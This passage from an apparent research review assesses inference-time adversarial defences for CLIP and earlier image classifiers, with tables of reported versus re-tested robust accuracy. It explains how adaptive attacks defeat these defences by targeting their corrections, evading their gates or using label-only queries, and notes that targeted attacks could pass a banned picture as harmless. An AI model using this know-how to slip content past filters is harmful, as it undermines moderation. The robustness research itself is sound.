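CSR works well against the patch attack, even though the attack can change the pixels under the patch by any amount. The filter removes much of the patch's pattern, and the attack leaves the rest of the image intact. But a colour change survives the filter, so CSR's anchor is misleading too.

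The same attack might defeat ATAC and AGC, though neither paper tests this. Flipping, rotating or warping an image moves its pixels but leaves its overall colours unchanged, so the transformed views would probably keep most of the attack.

### Attackers who know the defence

In every test so far, the attacker prepared the image without taking the defence into account. *ATAC* also runs two adaptive attacks on each of two defences, ATAC and TTC. One is designed to cause a wrong answer even after the correction, and the other to get the image past the gate so that the defence leaves it uncorrected. The table gives averages over six datasets at 4/255.

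| | ATAC | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under standard PGD (%) | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Accuracy when the attack targets the correction (%) | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Accuracy when the attack evades the gate (%) | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Attack time per image (seconds) | 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.15 |

ATAC loses about nine tenths of its robust accuracy when the attack targets its correction. The paper suggests that this attack finds changes that still work after the image is flipped or rotated. The flipped and rotated copies are then assigned the same wrong class as the attacked image, so the correction has no useful direction to follow.

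Evading ATAC's gate is harder. The gate opens when the views all shift in the same direction, and an attack that strongly raises the loss tends to cause that shift, so the attacker has to balance raising the loss against keeping the gate closed. Against this attack, ATAC keeps 47.5% accuracy on Caltech256 and 45.8% on Pets, but only 9.2% on EuroSAT.

The paper calls the remaining robustness "nontrivial", which is generous for an average of 7.2%. On EuroSAT, ATAC scores 6.3% when the attack targets its correction, while random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. An attacker who knows the defence can also try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so 7.2% is an upper limit on ATAC's average accuracy against such an attacker. Both attacks were short, and longer ones might lower accuracy further.

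All the accuracies under adaptive attack are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used about 240 images per dataset. That is enough to establish a fall of 50 to 70 points but not to compare results that differ by two or three. TTC's counterattack also had a budget of 2/255 instead of the 4/255 used in the paper's main experiments, which may have contributed to its low scores.

The paper counts the longer attack time as an advantage for ATAC. Attacking a thousand images takes about 11 minutes against ATAC, at 0.65 seconds each, and at most two and a half minutes against TTC. The extra time would do little to deter someone who wants a single picture misclassified.

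Most other recent defences lack comparable evidence. The CSR paper includes several kinds of attack on undefended CLIP but no adaptive attack. Li and colleagues test AGC only with PGD, without AutoAttack or any targeted, label-free or adaptive attack, so it is unknown how much of AGC's 83% to 93% average robust accuracy would remain under those attacks. The main experiments on ReACT-CLIP also include no adaptive attack. The CLIPure paper reports attacks on the complete defence, but its original results came from a faulty attack.

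AGC and ATAC may be easier to attack than defences that run an optimisation on every image. To get gradients through an optimisation, an attacker has to differentiate through many steps, and often has to approximate. Rotating images, averaging embeddings and adding vectors are differentiable operations, so gradients can pass through them directly. One older defence had a reported accuracy of 69.7% when its developers tested it with an approximate attack. Croce and colleagues noticed that it used only forward passes, so they computed the gradients without the approximation and measured 33.7%.

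### The record of nine earlier defences

Croce and colleagues re-tested that defence and eight others in 2022. All nine protected conventional image classifiers by running an iterative procedure on each image, usually gradient steps. They tailored the attack to each defence, assuming the attacker knew everything about it except its random choices. They took gradients through the whole defence where they could. Otherwise they approximated the gradients, reused adversarial images computed on the underlying classifier, or ran an attack that uses only the final label.

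The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, whose results are at 2/255. The last column gives the same classifier's results without the defence.

| Defence | What it does at inference | Running time | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | No defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| ATLD | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
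| Anti-Adv | Makes the classifier more confident in its answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| HD | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Closed-loop control | Adjusts the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| ADP | Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
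| Contrastive reversal | Changes pixels so that transformed copies agree | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| SOAP | Changes pixels so that two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training had already made five of the classifiers robust. Adding a defence made four of them less robust and left the fifth unchanged. The other four classifiers had little or no robustness of their own. Their defences added 4 to 34 points, but took 4 to 518 times as long to run.

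Anti-Adv shows how a defence can look effective without helping. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the class it has already chosen, which should almost never change the prediction. The extra confidence flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on the loss make little progress. An attack that uses only the final label reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

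Six of the nine original papers relied mainly on attacks computed on the underlying classifier, as most papers on CLIP defences do now. Those CLIP defences also protect a model with almost no robustness of its own, so they resemble closed-loop control, ADP and SOAP more than the defences built on adversarially trained classifiers. ATAC scored 7.2% under adaptive attack, within the 3.7% to 33.7% range of those three.

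The study covers neither CLIP nor defences that average or move embeddings. Croce and colleagues still consider defences at inference promising, but they recommend weighing any gain in robustness against the extra computation. They also suggest that a slow defence could be useful if it forced the attacker to do even more work.

### What should the attacker be allowed to know?

Researchers disagree about which of these tests should count. Malik and colleagues agree with Sheng and colleagues that attackers realistically know only the public version of CLIP, and trace this assumption to the papers on TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and DefendCLIP. On this view, standard PGD on undefended CLIP is the relevant threat, and an adaptive attack requires an unusually well-informed attacker.

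*ATAC* takes the opposite position, that a proper evaluation of an inference-time defence must include adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues recommend them for every such defence, and add that an adaptive attack weaker than an ordinary one suggests the test is faulty.

An attacker who can send images to the system and see its answers does not need to know how the defence works, because the answers already reflect it. Square Attack, which defeated CLIPure-Cos, works this way. The narrower assumption therefore requires an attacker who neither knows the defence nor can test images against it, but many classifiers answer anyone who sends an image.

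An attacker could also defeat a defence without knowing it exists. Websites routinely crop, resize and compress uploaded pictures, so an attacker may want a perturbation that survives these changes. Such a perturbation might also survive the flips, warps and blurring that many CLIP defences rely on.

The narrower assumption does not justify testing only with the true label either. Someone who wants a banned picture to pass as a harmless one has a particular wrong class in mind, so the attack is targeted. ATAC's accuracy is 46 points lower against targeted attacks than against standard PGD, even though the targeted attackers know nothing about ATAC.
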